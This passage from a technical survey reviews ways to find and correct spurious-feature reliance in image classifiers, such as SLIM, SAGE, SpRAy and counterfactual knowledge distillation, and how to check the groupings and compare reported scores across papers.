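SLIM keeps a small part of the dataset and trains only on that. By this stage, label spreading has given every image a probability that the model's attention was correct. Xuan and colleagues then take four more steps:

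1. Drop the images in which the attention was probably wrong.
2. Run k-means on the attention-weighted features $F_A$ of the remaining images, which should describe the core feature. Cluster the inverse-weighted features $F_{\bar{A}}$, which should describe the surroundings, separately.
3. Cross the two sets of clusters. On Waterbirds, two core clusters and three clusters of surroundings give six subgroups.
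4. Sample from every subgroup, taking more images from the less uniform ones.

The measure of uniformity is the average distance between a cluster's images and its centre. If core cluster $i$ has average distance $d_i$ and the total budget is $N$ images, the cluster gets

$$n_i = N \, \frac{d_i}{\sum_j d_j}$$

The same rule divides $n_i$ among the cluster's subgroups, using distances in the space of surroundings:

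$$n_{ij} = n_i \, \frac{d_{ij}}{\sum_k d_{ik}}$$

Suppose the budget is 400 images and two core clusters have average distances of 1 and 3. The first gets 400 × 1/4 = 100 images and the second gets 300. If the second cluster has two kinds of surroundings, with average distances of 1 and 2, the first kind gets 100 of its 300 images and the second gets 200.

The idea is that a few examples can represent a cluster of nearly identical images, while a varied cluster needs more. The formula doesn't include the number of images in a subgroup, so a majority group gets no extra share for being large.

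However, the formula can require more images than a subgroup has. On Waterbirds, the best budget was 10% of the training set, which is about 480 images, or an average of 80 per subgroup, but the training set has only 56 waterbirds on land. Worst-group accuracy was 82.4% with a budget of 5%, 89.1% with 10% and 82.3% with 12%, so adding about 96 images to the best budget lowered it by nearly 7 points. On CelebA, where the smallest group has 1,387 images, worst-group accuracy was about 89% with every budget from 5% to 20%. Xuan and colleagues link the best budget to the sizes of the subgroups, but tuning it by worst-group accuracy requires group labels on some held-out images.

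### Does the first step discard minority groups?

Suppose a network classifies a waterbird on land as a landbird because it attends to the trees behind the bird. SLIM drops the image because the network's attention is wrong, even though a balanced dataset needs such images. If SLIM's first step removed 60% of the waterbirds on land in the Waterbirds dataset, only 22 would be left.

The theory behind SLIM doesn't settle the question. Xuan and colleagues start from an earlier theorem about a simplified two-layer network. Each image contains a core feature of strength $\beta_c$ and a spurious feature of strength $\beta_s$, and a share $\alpha$ of the images follow the correlation. Early in training, the network hardly learns the core feature if

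$$\beta_c < \beta_s \, (2\alpha - 1)^{1/3}$$

When 95% of images follow the correlation, the core feature must be at least 97% as strong as the spurious feature to avoid this. The threshold falls to 58% when 60% of images follow the correlation, and to zero in a balanced dataset. Xuan and colleagues argue that an image with correct attention has a core feature the network could learn even from skewed data, so the network should learn it more easily from balanced data. But the argument assumes a balanced dataset, and too few minority images may survive to make one. Xuan and colleagues describe the result only as an "inspirational hint".

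Evidence from another method suggests that the risk depends on the dataset. In *Decompose-and-Compose*, Hosseini Noohdani, Hosseini and colleagues compared the average attention that ordinarily trained networks gave to core and spurious pixels. On Waterbirds, bird pixels received more attention than background pixels, and the difference was largest for the images with the lowest loss, which mostly come from the majority groups. Dropping images with wrong attention would therefore remove a larger share of the minority groups than of the majority groups. On Dominoes, the network attended mainly to the spurious digit, again most clearly in low-loss images, so the same step would remove mostly majority images.

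Xuan and colleagues don't report how many minority images survive. The human judgements affect only this step, and doubling them from 60 to 120 raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 11 points, which shows that the quality of the attention scores matters. The high final accuracy makes it unlikely that the minority groups disappear entirely. Running SLIM without the first step would be a more direct test. It's worth clustering the surroundings before and after dropping images, and restoring some images to any cluster that has nearly vanished.

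### SLIM's results

Xuan and colleagues applied the selection to the training set and then trained as usual. In a separate experiment, they applied it to the validation set and then retrained the last layer. The table gives worst-group accuracy, using their figures for the other methods.

| Method | Human labels | Waterbirds | CelebA | ISIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 62.6% | 47.7% | 56.7% |
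| GEORGE | None | 76.2% | 54.9% | 58.8% |
| SLIM, training images | 120 to 200 attention judgements | 89.1% | 89.4% | 79.1% |
| SLIM, validation images | 40 to 70 attention judgements | 91.0% | 89.4% | 74.0% |
| Last-layer retraining | Groups of all validation images | 89.6% | 87.3% | 71.9% |
| Group DRO | Groups of all training images | 89.9% | 88.9% | 66.8% |

SLIM came within a point of Group DRO on Waterbirds using 120 judgements, while Group DRO used 4,795 group labels. CelebA is again the better test for the version that uses validation images, because the Waterbirds validation set is already balanced.

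SLIM's largest improvement over Group DRO was 12.3 points, on ISIC. This gain may not come from balancing the coloured patches, since retraining on the true patch labels didn't help when Sohoni and colleagues tried it. SLIM also raised average accuracy on ISIC from 79.0% to 88.5%, while the average fell by about 5 points on Waterbirds and CelebA. The selection may have improved the ISIC results by removing confusing images.

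On NICO, where ordinary training had a worst-group accuracy of only 11.9%, SLIM reached 78.0% with 40 judgements, compared with 73.3% for Group DRO.

Using fewer judgements made the results worse and sometimes unstable. With 10 judgements on Waterbirds validation images, worst-group accuracy was 78.9%, with a standard deviation of 8.7 points across runs. With 25, it was 89.2%. On CelebA training images, reducing the judgements from 200 to 100 lowered accuracy by 3 points. Limiting the attention space to two dimensions had little effect. With 60 judgements on Waterbirds, accuracy was 78.2% with two dimensions and 79.7% with ten, and with 120 judgements there was no difference.

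Xuan and colleagues also measured how well the retrained networks' attention matched boxes drawn around the objects. Their score is the overlap between the box and the Grad-CAM map for the correct class, divided by the sum of that overlap and the largest overlap for any other class. If the two overlaps are 0.4 and 0.2, the score is 0.4/0.6 = 0.67. A score of 0.5 means the map for a wrong class fits the box just as well.

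| Method | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average | ImageNet-9, worst group | ImageNet-9, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.55 |
| Group DRO | 0.49 | 0.52 | – | – |
| SLIM, training images | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.68 |

SLIM scored highest in both comparisons, although 0.53 is only slightly above the level at which the two classes' maps fit equally well. SLIM also has an advantage in this test because it used Grad-CAM maps to choose its training images.

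### Ranking images by their spurious cues

Another way to select images is to sort each class by how strongly spurious cues appear. Moayeri, Wang and colleagues (2022) did this for ImageNet in *Spuriosity Rankings*. Like Neuhaus and colleagues, they used a network trained to resist small, misleading changes to its input. For each of the 1,000 classes, they took the five penultimate-layer activations that contributed most to the class score. Crowd workers looked at the images with the highest values of each activation, along with heatmaps, and judged whether the activation responded to the main object or to something else. Of the 5,000 pairs of class and activation, 630 were spurious, affecting 357 classes.

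An image's spuriosity is the average of its spurious activations, each measured in standard deviations from the class mean:

$$s(x) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{i \in S} \frac{r_i(x) - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

$S$ is the set of spurious activations for the class, $r_i(x)$ is the value of activation $i$ for the image, and $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are its mean and standard deviation over the class. Suppose a class has two spurious activations with means of 1 and 4 and standard deviations of 1 and 2. An image with values of 3 and 5 is 2 standard deviations above the first mean and 0.5 above the second, so its spuriosity is the average, 1.25. In the otter class, the highest-ranked images show otters in water and the lowest-ranked show otters on land.

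The score describes which cues an image contains, so Moayeri and colleagues measured models' reliance on those cues separately. They compared each model's accuracy on the ten highest-ranked and ten lowest-ranked validation images in each of the 357 classes. All 89 models did worse on the lowest-ranked images, by 10 to 30 percentage points. Classes with a large gap in one model tended to have a large gap in others, with an average correlation of 0.69. They conclude that the training data affects these biases far more than the training method does. But the gaps would also correlate across models if some of the lowest-ranked images were hard for other reasons, such as an unusual pose.

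To reduce the gap, they retrained only the final layer of five models, using the 100 lowest-ranked training images from each class. They stopped when the gap fell below 5 points, which lowered overall validation accuracy by 1 to 3 points. Using 100 random images from each class instead did not close the gap.

In 15.7% of the classes, models did worse on high-ranked images, where the spurious cues were present, than on low-ranked ones. Accuracy on car wheels was 54.2 points lower for the highest-ranked images, because these often showed most of a car and models labelled them as cars. Adding more low-ranked images won't correct such mistakes. Many of the highest-ranked images in these classes were mislabelled or showed several objects, so the ranking can also help find images that need new labels or tighter cropping.

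### Selecting images of middling confidence

Clustering a whole dataset often fails to separate out small groups. O'Mahony, Nikolov and O'Sullivan therefore cluster only the images with a class score near zero, where the network doesn't strongly predict either answer (*Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations*, 2024). They expect images just above zero to include members of the class that lack the spurious feature, and images just below zero to include non-members that have it.

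On CelebA, they proceeded as follows:

1. Take the 2,000 images with scores nearest zero for each class. After removing duplicates, this left 3,839 of the 162,770 training images.
2. Ask BLIP, a model that answers questions about images, whether each person is blond. Remove the 1,679 images for which its answer disagreed with the label.
3. Divide the remaining 2,160 images into clusters, using k-means on their penultimate-layer activations. Start with two clusters and add more until a pattern appears.
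4. Have a person look at 50 images from each cluster and choose the cluster for retraining.
5. Refit the last layer on that cluster and some randomly chosen training images, which keep the network from forgetting the majority groups.

Three clusters were enough. One contained images with odd lighting and other unusual features, and another showed women with hair between blond and brown. The network's mistakes on both seemed understandable. The researchers chose the third cluster for retraining because it showed clearly blond people with short hair or masculine features, including many blond men. The choice of cluster matters because retraining on an unsuitable one didn't reliably help and sometimes made the network worse.

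Worst-group accuracy rose from 47.8% to 85.5% on CelebA and from 68.4% to 87.8% on Waterbirds, without group labels. When O'Mahony and colleagues clustered all of CelebA without first selecting examples by confidence, no cluster revealed a spurious feature.

The selection has two weaknesses. Filtering by BLIP's answers removed 44% of the images, and if BLIP also tends to associate blond hair with women, the filter may have removed correctly labelled blond men. The selection also misses images that the network confidently gets wrong. The 3,839 images contained 55% of the network's training errors, so the other 45% had scores further from zero.

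A direction in latent space that separates a network's mistakes from its correct predictions may find minority images better than the network's confidence does. *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space* (2022) fits one such direction for each class with a linear classifier. The experiment used CelebA, with age as the class and gender as the spurious feature. Women made up 39.5% of the people labelled old but 55.0% of those the network misclassified. Ranking images along the fitted direction put more of the minority gender at the top than ranking them by confidence did.

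### Collecting new images

Selection can't fill an empty group, such as malignant lesions beside a coloured patch in ISIC. Someone has to collect or create those images.

There appears to be no published case in which groups formed from a model's internals guided the collection of new training data. The closest examples start from something else:

- *Data-Centric Debugging* (2022) starts from a small sample of images that a model gets wrong. It searches a large, unreliably labelled pool for similar images and adds them to the training set. The starting point is known errors, and the pool already exists.
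- For *ASPIRE* (2023), three annotators collected 750 new images for Hard ImageNet, a set of ImageNet classes with strong spurious cues. They looked for images of each class with and without spurious features that earlier researchers had identified. These images were for testing, not training.

Collecting more images in the same way is inefficient because, as Moayeri and colleagues point out, the spurious cues would remain just as correlated with the labels. At the proportions in Waterbirds, finding 500 more waterbirds on land would take about 43,000 new bird photographs, or about 10,000 if someone photographed only waterbirds.

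Groups make it clearer which examples to collect. If a cluster of water scenes contains mostly waterbirds, the dataset needs landbirds on water as well as waterbirds away from it. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* uses the term "hard negatives" for images that contain the spurious feature but not the class, such as railway tracks with no train. A concept direction could help find these images in an unlabelled collection. It would rank the images by how strongly they show tracks, and a person would then pick out those without a train.

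New images can introduce a new spurious feature. If every malignant lesion with a patch came from one hospital, a network could learn to recognise that hospital's camera. Collecting images of both classes from each new source reduces this risk.

### Recombining existing images

*Decompose-and-Compose* uses attention maps to create minority images from majority ones. Hosseini Noohdani and colleagues take two low-loss images from different classes, such as a waterbird on water and a landbird on land. They hide the pixels with the lowest attention scores, one fifth of the image at a time, and find the point where the loss starts to rise sharply. The prediction depends most on the pixels still visible at that point. Pasting the waterbird's visible pixels over the landbird's background gives a waterbird on land. They fill any gaps with the batch's average colour and train the last layer on both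 the original and the combined images.

The attention map alone doesn't show whether the visible part is the bird or the background. Hosseini Noohdani and colleagues try both assumptions and keep whichever gives better results on validation data. The method is designed for spurious features that occupy their own part of the image, so it can't separate a digit from its colour.

### Generating images for small clusters

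An image generator can produce new examples instead of rearranging old ones. Luo, Zhao and Liu (2026), in *SAGE*, use clusters to decide what to generate:

1. Compute CLIP embeddings of the training images and cluster them within each class. The clustering algorithm, affinity propagation, chooses typical images as cluster centres and doesn't need the number of clusters in advance.
2. Fine-tune the image generator Stable Diffusion on the training images. Each cluster gets its own invented word, which the generator learns to associate with the cluster's appearance. The prompt combines the class name with this word.
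3. Merge clusters whose invented words ended up with very similar meanings.
4. Generate as many images as the training set contains, choosing small clusters more often, and train the classifier on the real and generated images together.
5. Generate a second set with equal numbers from every merged cluster, and use it to refit the last layer.

In the fourth step, the probability of choosing a merged cluster is inversely proportional to its size. With three clusters of 25, 100 and 400 images, about 76% of the generated images come from the smallest, 19% from the middle one and 5% from the largest.

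The clusters come from CLIP, not from the classifier that needs correcting, so like GEORGE's BiT clusters they show only which features are present.

After clustering, Luo and colleagues measured the clusters' purity with respect to the spurious feature. In MetaShift, their third dataset, the training images show cats with sofas or beds and dogs with benches or bikes, while the test images show cats and dogs with shelves. The last column gives the purity that a single cluster per class would have, calculated from Luo and colleagues' group sizes.

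| Dataset | Clusters | Purity | Purity with one cluster per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 180 | 93.7% | 86.0% |
| CelebA | 1,089 | 98.2% | 58.0% |
| MetaShift | 113 | 72.5% | 63.2% |

Only the CelebA clusters are far purer than the classes. Small clusters tend to be purer by chance, and the Waterbirds clusters average just 33 images. These figures combine training and validation images, but SAGE clusters only the training set, where minority images are much rarer in the case of Waterbirds.

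SAGE still improved worst-group accuracy on all three datasets without group labels. The table separates the effects of its two sets of generated images.

| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original images only | 73.2% | 44.6% | 64.2% |
| Generated images added to training | 77.5% | 49.8% | 70.3% |
| Last layer refitted on balanced real training images | 80.8% | 69.0% | 67.9% |
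| Last layer refitted on balanced generated images | 85.9% | 79.5% | 73.4% |
| Full SAGE | 89.5% | 85.7% | 79.1% |

Most of the gain comes from refitting the last layer. Generated images worked better for refitting than real images with the same clusters and sample sizes. Luo and colleagues attribute the difference to the real images they left out when they reduced the larger clusters. Another likely reason is that the network had already memorised many of the real images, as in Kirichenko and colleagues' experiments.

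Other methods do better on Waterbirds if they can use group labels for validation images. In Luo and colleagues' comparison, *Decompose-and-Compose* reached 92.3% on Waterbirds but only 81.9% on CelebA.

It's less clear how much the clusters help when generated images are added to the training set. Adding images from an unmodified Stable Diffusion, prompted with only the class name, lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds to 70.5%. With the fine-tuned generator, sampling clusters in proportion to their size gave 75.6%, and favouring small clusters gave 77.5%. This 1.9-point difference is small compared with the standard deviation of the ordinary network's accuracy across runs, which was 4.2 points. Generating a quarter as many images lowered accuracy to 65.9%, below the result with no generated images.

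Luo and colleagues estimate that the generated images raised the share of waterbirds on land from 1.2% to 12.5%. They based this estimate on the composition of the source clusters and didn't check the generated images. If the generator sometimes draws a landbird when the prompt asks for a waterbird on land, the new images will have wrong labels in the group that most needs correct ones. Checking a sample from each small cluster before training would catch this. It would also show whether the cluster reflects a spurious feature at all, since Luo and colleagues note that some small clusters may reflect only pose or lighting.

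Medical images are a harder test, because Stable Diffusion was probably trained on far fewer of them. On a version of ISIC in which hair and gel bubbles are the spurious features, SAGE had an area under the ROC curve of 57.8%, compared with 38.9% for ordinary training with standard image augmentation. This was the best result of the four methods compared, but only 7.8 percentage points above random guessing.

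## Checking whether the grouping worked

The first check is a trial on a planted feature, done before moving to the real data. The second is a count of correct labels in each group, done before retraining. The last is worst-group accuracy. Finding a fault early avoids unnecessary work on the later steps.

### A trial on a planted feature

In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) recommend a "dry run" before analysing the real model. This means training a network that has to use a known feature and checking whether the planned method finds it.

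Adding a watermark to one class doesn't guarantee that a network will use it, because the original content may be enough to classify the images. Zhou and colleagues therefore weaken the link between the original content and the labels. In a two-class task, they keep each label with probability $r$ and flip it otherwise, then add the watermark according to the new labels. A network that doesn't use the watermark has an expected accuracy of at most $\max(r, 1-r)$, which is 50% when $r = 0.5$. On 200 test images, guessing reaches 60% accuracy only about 0.3% of the time, so a network with 95% accuracy must be using the watermark.

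They trained 100 networks this way to distinguish pairs of similar bird species, each with one of five artefacts, such as a watermark, a blur or a shift in hue. Seventy networks exceeded 95% accuracy, so nearly all of the importance in their maps should have fallen on the altered region. None of the five mapping methods, which included Grad-CAM, achieved this consistently. The best, SHAP, put an average of 69% of the importance on regions covering 40% of the image, compared with 40% for a random map. The maps also tended to show a watermark's presence better than its absence.

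A map that misses part of a feature may still be good enough for sorting images, so the grouping should be tested separately. In *Cluster Paths*, Kroeger and Bindschaedler (2025) tested grouping on small photographs of cats and dogs. They usually gave cats a red patch and dogs a blue one. The trained network was 96.5% accurate on similar test images but only 54% accurate when the patch colours were random, which confirmed that it relied on the patches. They then clustered its activations separately at four layers and grouped images with the same sequence of clusters. Three sequences covered almost all of the 10,000 images.

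| Group | Images | Cats | Dogs | Patch colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4,578 | 52 | 4,526 | 4,576 blue, 2 red |
| Second | 4,572 | 4,531 | 41 | 4,567 red |
| Third | 847 | 416 | 431 | Mixed |

The most informative images are the few that were grouped with the other animal. At least 50 of the 52 cats in the first group had a blue patch, and at least 36 of the 41 dogs in the second had a red one. The grouping therefore followed the patch when the patch and the animal disagreed.

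Kroeger and Bindschaedler also report that the groups' purity fell from 0.96 to 0.54 when the colours were random. They measured purity by class, so a network that recognised the animals could also have produced the 0.96. The drop suggests that the groups depended on the patches.

This trial was easy because the patch was vivid and there were plenty of images of each kind. A trial is more useful if it is as hard as the real case. If the suspected feature is faint and only 1% of images break the correlation, the planted feature should also be faint, and only 1% of images should break its correlation.

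### How many labels are right in each group

Delzer and Bender tested the whole procedure under conditions of that kind in April 2026. They used five datasets with two classes each.

| Dataset | Core feature | Spurious feature |
|---|---|---|
| Squares (generated images) | Brightness of a small square | Brightness of the background |
| CelebA Smiling | Smile | Opacity of an added watermark |
| CelebA Blond | Hair colour | Gender |
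| Camelyon17 (tissue samples) | Signs of breast cancer | Colour cast that differs between two hospitals |
| Follicles (ovarian tissue) | Layers of cells around the egg | Size of the follicle |

They cut each of the first four datasets down to 1,000 images, 800 for training and 200 for validation, and made two versions of each. In the symmetric version, each class has 490 majority images and 10 minority images. In the asymmetric version, one class is evenly split and only the other has a minority group of 10. Follicles is a real dataset of 1,507 images, and they did not change its proportions.

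The reference model was a ResNet-18 trained from scratch on each version. On symmetric Squares, it correctly classified 97.5% of the validation images but only 1.8% of the worst group in the test set. Delzer and Bender then tried to recover the groups with SpRAy, which clusters relevance maps. The table gives their percentages for the smallest groups as counts.

| Dataset | Group | True size | Images SpRAy put there | Correct |
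|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | Dark square, dark background | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Squares, symmetric | Bright square, bright background | 10 | 11 | 9 |
| Squares, asymmetric | Bright square, dark background | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| Smiling, symmetric | Not smiling, opaque watermark | 10 | 30 | 6 |
| Smiling, symmetric | Smiling, faint watermark | 10 | 12 | 7 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | Cancer, first hospital | 10 | 11 | 8 |
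| Camelyon17, asymmetric | Cancer, second hospital | 10 | 11 | 9 |
| Follicles | Early stage, large | 125 | 92 | 70 |
| Follicles | Later stage, small | 114 | 145 | 92 |

SpRAy gave no usable labels for either version of CelebA Blond, for asymmetric Smiling, or for the healthy tissue in symmetric Camelyon17. Only Squares, with the simplest spurious feature, had consistently accurate labels.

The Smiling result shows why assignments have to be checked separately for each group. SpRAy put 30 images in the group of unsmiling faces with an opaque watermark, but only six belonged there, and it missed four others that did. Yet it labeled 964 of all 1,000 images correctly, an accuracy of about 96%. Assigning every image to its class's majority group would have been 98% accurate without finding any minority examples.

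Errors of this size undo much of the balancing. If someone sampled equally from the four inferred groups, about 10% of the unsmiling faces in the sample would have an opaque watermark, compared with 71% of the smiling ones. A network could then classify 80% of the sample correctly from the watermark alone, compared with 50% if the sampling used the true group labels.

Larger groups can be mislabelled too. In asymmetric Camelyon17, the healthy tissue was split evenly between the hospitals, but only about two thirds of its labels were correct.

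Without true labels, a person can check a sample of perhaps 30 images from each inferred group. This shows how many images in a group don't belong there, but it's much harder to find images that belong in the group and were put in another. Only 4 of the 470 unsmiling faces that SpRAy put in the majority group were minority examples, so a random sample of 50 would usually contain none. The concept-direction loop described earlier can help find them.

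### How much the labels depended on a person

Even these labels took a lot of manual work. Delzer and Bender first ran four standard clustering algorithms, including k-means and DBSCAN, on the spectral embedding. The results were almost never usable, and only DBSCAN occasionally came close. They suspect the extreme differences in group size caused the problem.

The researchers got better labels by plotting the embedding with t-SNE and UMAP and outlining the clusters by hand in ViRelAy, a program for browsing such plots alongside the images. UMAP usually separated the groups more sharply but often split the majority group into several pieces. With t-SNE, the images usually formed a continuous range from one value of the spurious feature to the other. Comparing several plots worked best.

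The plots distort distances, so this success doesn't make them a safe input for a clustering algorithm. A person can look at the images and ignore a meaningless gap in the plot. Delzer and Bender also knew which feature they were looking for, and they doubt that someone without that knowledge would have found the same clusters. Their label counts are therefore probably optimistic for an unknown feature.

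The choice of layer had the largest effect on label quality. For Squares, a layer in the middle of the network separated bright from dark backgrounds clearly, while the penultimate layer split the majority group into fragments. The other datasets usually needed one of the last layers. The right settings could not be chosen by how clear the heatmaps looked, because sensible-looking maps often gave poor clusters on CelebA and rough-looking maps gave good ones on Squares. The maps seem to work when they are consistent within a group and differ between groups.

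Some clusters were clear but followed a different feature. In symmetric Camelyon17, a few images from one hospital had a black bar across them. By chance, all of them were in the healthy class, and SpRAy grouped them by the bar instead of the colour cast. In CelebA Blond, SpRAy often grouped people by background colour instead of gender.

Delzer and Bender count these cases as failures because they were trying to recover the intended groups, but the same cases might be successes for someone searching for unknown problems. A bar that appears in only one class is a spurious feature, and the network may well have used it. Delzer and Bender didn't test this, but pasting the bar into images of cancerous tissue would show whether it changes the predictions.

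The watermark result is more surprising because SpRAy had picked out the source tag on horse photographs. But that tag was either present or absent, while every face here had a watermark whose opacity varied continuously. Each minority group also had only ten images.

### Accuracy after correction

Delzer and Bender corrected each reference model with Group DRO, last-layer retraining and two versions of ClArC. One version was the projective ClArC described earlier. The other, RR-ClArC, trains the network further with a penalty on how strongly its output responds to the concept direction. They applied each method once with true group labels and once with SpRAy's labels.

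The main measure was average group accuracy, the unweighted average of the accuracies in the four groups. A network that uses only the spurious feature scores 50% on a symmetric dataset. The table covers the five versions for which SpRAy gave enough labels, and lists the result for true labels first and for SpRAy's labels second.

| Dataset | Uncorrected | Last-layer retraining | Group DRO | Projective ClArC | RR-ClArC |
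|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1% | 52.1 / 52.1 | 61.3 / 64.2 | 78.6 / 76.1 | 79.6 / 86.8 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1% | 73.9 / 68.8 | 77.1 / 76.8 | 85.2 / 76.2 | 92.4 / 90.4 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3% | 57.5 / 54.0 | 56.3 / 59.6 | 65.9 / 64.6 | 68.7 / 57.0 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4% | 81.8 / 77.5 | 81.0 / 77.0 | 81.5 / 76.5 | 75.1 / 75.8 |
| Follicles | 72.5% | 82.7 / 76.1 | 79.2 / 73.5 | 76.6 / 78.3 | 79.8 / 68.8 |

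Averaged over these five rows, last-layer retraining gained 5.9 points with true labels and 2.0 with labels inferred by SpRAy. Projective ClArC gained 13.9 with true labels and 10.7 with inferred ones, and RR-ClArC gained 15.4 and 12.1. Inferred labels kept about three quarters of the benefit for the two ClArC methods but only about a third for last-layer retraining. These averages exclude the four dataset versions where the inferred labels were too poor to use.

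Small differences in the table mean little. On symmetric Squares, RR-ClArC's results with SpRAy's labels differed by 7.2 points from its results with the true labels, even though the two sets of labels were almost identical.

The comparison also puts last-layer retraining at a disadvantage. Kirichenko and colleagues recommend using held-out images for it, but Delzer and Bender used training images so that every method had the same data. For most datasets, that meant eight images from each of four groups, and the network had usually memorised all 32, which left almost no error to learn from. In Follicles, where each group had 93 images and the network was only 81.6% accurate on them, last-layer retraining with true labels gained 10.2 points.

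Average group accuracy can rise while worst-group accuracy falls. On symmetric CelebA Blond, last-layer retraining with true labels raised the average from 72.7% to 73.1% but lowered worst-group accuracy from 38.2% to 35.8%. Checking the grouping therefore requires both figures, and the accuracy of each of the four groups also helps.

### A correction that needs no groups

Counterfactual knowledge distillation, which doesn't use group labels, had the highest average group accuracy on six of the nine dataset versions and the second highest on two. On symmetric Smiling, it reached 79.6%, compared with 68.7% for the best other method with true labels.

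A counterfactual here is an edited copy of an image, changed just enough to make the network predict the other class. *Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation* (2023) calls it "true" if the edit changed the core feature and "false" if it changed a spurious one. In Delzer and Bender's version, the procedure has four steps:

1. For each image, use an image generator to produce counterfactuals.
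2. Show each original and its edited copy to a teacher, who decides whether the class has really changed.
3. If it hasn't, add the edited copy to the data with the original label. Discard the true counterfactuals.
4. Train the network further on the enlarged dataset.

If the network relies on the watermark, making a faint watermark opaque on an unsmiling face may be enough to change the prediction to "smiling". The mouth is the same, so the teacher keeps the label "not smiling" for the edited copy. The copy belongs to the minority group of unsmiling faces with an opaque watermark, which are scarce in the dataset.

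The method can therefore work when a minority group is empty and last-layer retraining has no examples from that group to balance. Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025) report in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* that it remained effective on Squares and Smiling even when the spurious feature matched the class in every image.

The teacher's answers also matter. On Squares, a human teacher improved the network, while one that answered at random reduced its accuracy to chance, so the gain doesn't come simply from having more images.

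The image generator matters just as much. On symmetric Camelyon17, the generator designed for this method raised average group accuracy from 55.3% to 78.7%. Of three other generators, one made no difference and two made the network worse.

The method's lead warrants caution. Bender and Delzer's 2026 comparison isn't independent, because Bender helped develop the method and Delzer is an author of the 2025 paper. The teacher in that comparison was a second network trained on data without the spurious correlation, which nobody would have in practice. It judged four edited copies of each image, or 4,000 copies for a dataset of 1,000 images. A person could label the groups of all 1,000 images with fewer decisions, but a person judging edited copies doesn't have to know the spurious feature beforehand.

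The method also failed once, on asymmetric Camelyon17, and Delzer and Bender couldn't work out why. Average group accuracy stayed at 75.4%, but worst-group accuracy fell from 42.1% to 36.2%. The edited tissue images looked plausible to them, but judging such images properly takes a specialist.

### Tuning with two minority examples

Most corrections have settings to choose, such as the layer or the strength of a penalty. Researchers usually try many combinations and keep the one that does best on validation images. In all of Delzer and Bender's datasets except Follicles, each minority group had only two validation images.

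In a symmetric dataset, one mistake on a minority image lowers average group accuracy by 12.5 points, compared with about a quarter of a point for a majority image. The choice of settings therefore depends mostly on the four minority images.

Suppose there is one minority group, with two images in the validation set, and a network classifies 30% of that group's images correctly in general. It will get both validation images right 9% of the time. If someone tries 50 settings that all perform this poorly, and their results are independent, at least one will almost certainly get a perfect score on the minority group. A much better network, right on 80% of minority images, has a 36% chance of getting at least one of the two wrong and scoring below the poor one.

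In the study, validation accuracy for projective ClArC on asymmetric CelebA Blond was highest when the correction came after the first layer, but test accuracy was highest when it came after the sixth. On Follicles with true labels, the chosen version reached 76.6% on the test set, but computing the concept direction by covariance, with everything else unchanged, would have given 81.1%.

Wrong group labels make the choice of network even worse. On symmetric Smiling with SpRAy's labels, the selected RR-ClArC network scored 57.0%, but another of the 20 best candidates on validation data would have done about as well as the network chosen with true labels. The noisy labels still allowed a good correction, but it wasn't selected because validation images were mislabelled.

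Estimating accuracy on a group to within about 10 percentage points takes roughly 100 examples. If the group makes up 1% of the data, the validation set needs about 10,000 images to include that many. Searching for minority examples and labeling those usually takes less work.

Methods with few settings have an advantage when that isn't possible, because with fewer attempts, a good result is less likely to be due to luck. Delzer and Bender think this is why Group DRO's results were relatively steady. Other researchers tune without true group labels. Garg and colleagues choose settings by the accuracy on the worst inferred group, which is only as reliable as the grouping. Counterfactual knowledge distillation uses "feedback accuracy", the share of validation counterfactuals that the teacher accepts as true. If 30 of 100 edits change the mouth before correction and 85 do afterwards, feedback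 accuracy rises from 0.30 to 0.85. This measure doesn't require minority examples, but it depends on the image generator.

### Comparing scores from different papers

Worst-group accuracy figures from different papers can't be compared directly. For an uncorrected network on Waterbirds, Xuan and colleagues report 62.6% and *ExMap* reports 76.8%. The *ExMap* figure is higher than the 76.2% that Sohoni and colleagues reached after correcting their network with GEORGE.

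Part of the variation comes from the choice of network. In *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025) trained five pretrained networks with the same settings except batch size, which depended on the dataset. The table gives worst-group accuracy without any correction.

| Network | Waterbirds | ISIC |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 46% | 37% |
| ResNet-50 | 63% | 22% |
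| ResNeXt | 70% | 42% |
| ViT-B/16 | 65% | 16% |
| DeiT | 66% | 12% |

The networks differ by up to 24 points on Waterbirds, as much as many corrections gain. Their ranking also changes between datasets, with ResNet-18 the worst of the five on Waterbirds but the second best on ISIC.

The choice of network can't fully explain the differences in scores, because the ResNet-50 here scored 63% and the one in *ExMap*, also pretrained on ImageNet, scored 76.8%. The learning rate, the number of training passes and the rule for choosing the final network all affect the result. Sagawa and colleagues' results with and without early stopping show how large such effects can be.

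Tables in research papers often combine results from several sources. *ExMap* reran some of the competing methods and copied the results of others, and Luo and colleagues took the scores of published methods from the original papers. A method in such a table can appear better because it started from a better network.

Results can also differ between papers with overlapping authors. For Follicles, both Bender and colleagues and Delzer and Bender report 83.9% after counterfactual knowledge distillation. But Bender and colleagues report 65.9% for the uncorrected network and Delzer and Bender report 72.5%, so the gain is 18.0 points in the first paper and 11.4 in the second. For last-layer retraining, they report 73.3% and 82.7%, respectively.

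A fair comparison starts every method from the same trained network and repeats the experiment with several random seeds. It should include a correction using true group labels, which shows how much the results could improve with better groups, and another using random groups of the same sizes, which shows how much of the gain comes from resampling alone.

### When the true groups may be the wrong ones

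All of these checks treat the annotated groups as the right ones. Serianni, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Attention IoU*, question this for CelebA. They measure how far two attention maps overlap. After scaling each map to sum to one, the score is

$$\text{score}(A, B) = \frac{\sum_i A_i B_i}{\sum_i \left(\frac{A_i + B_i}{2}\right)^2}$$

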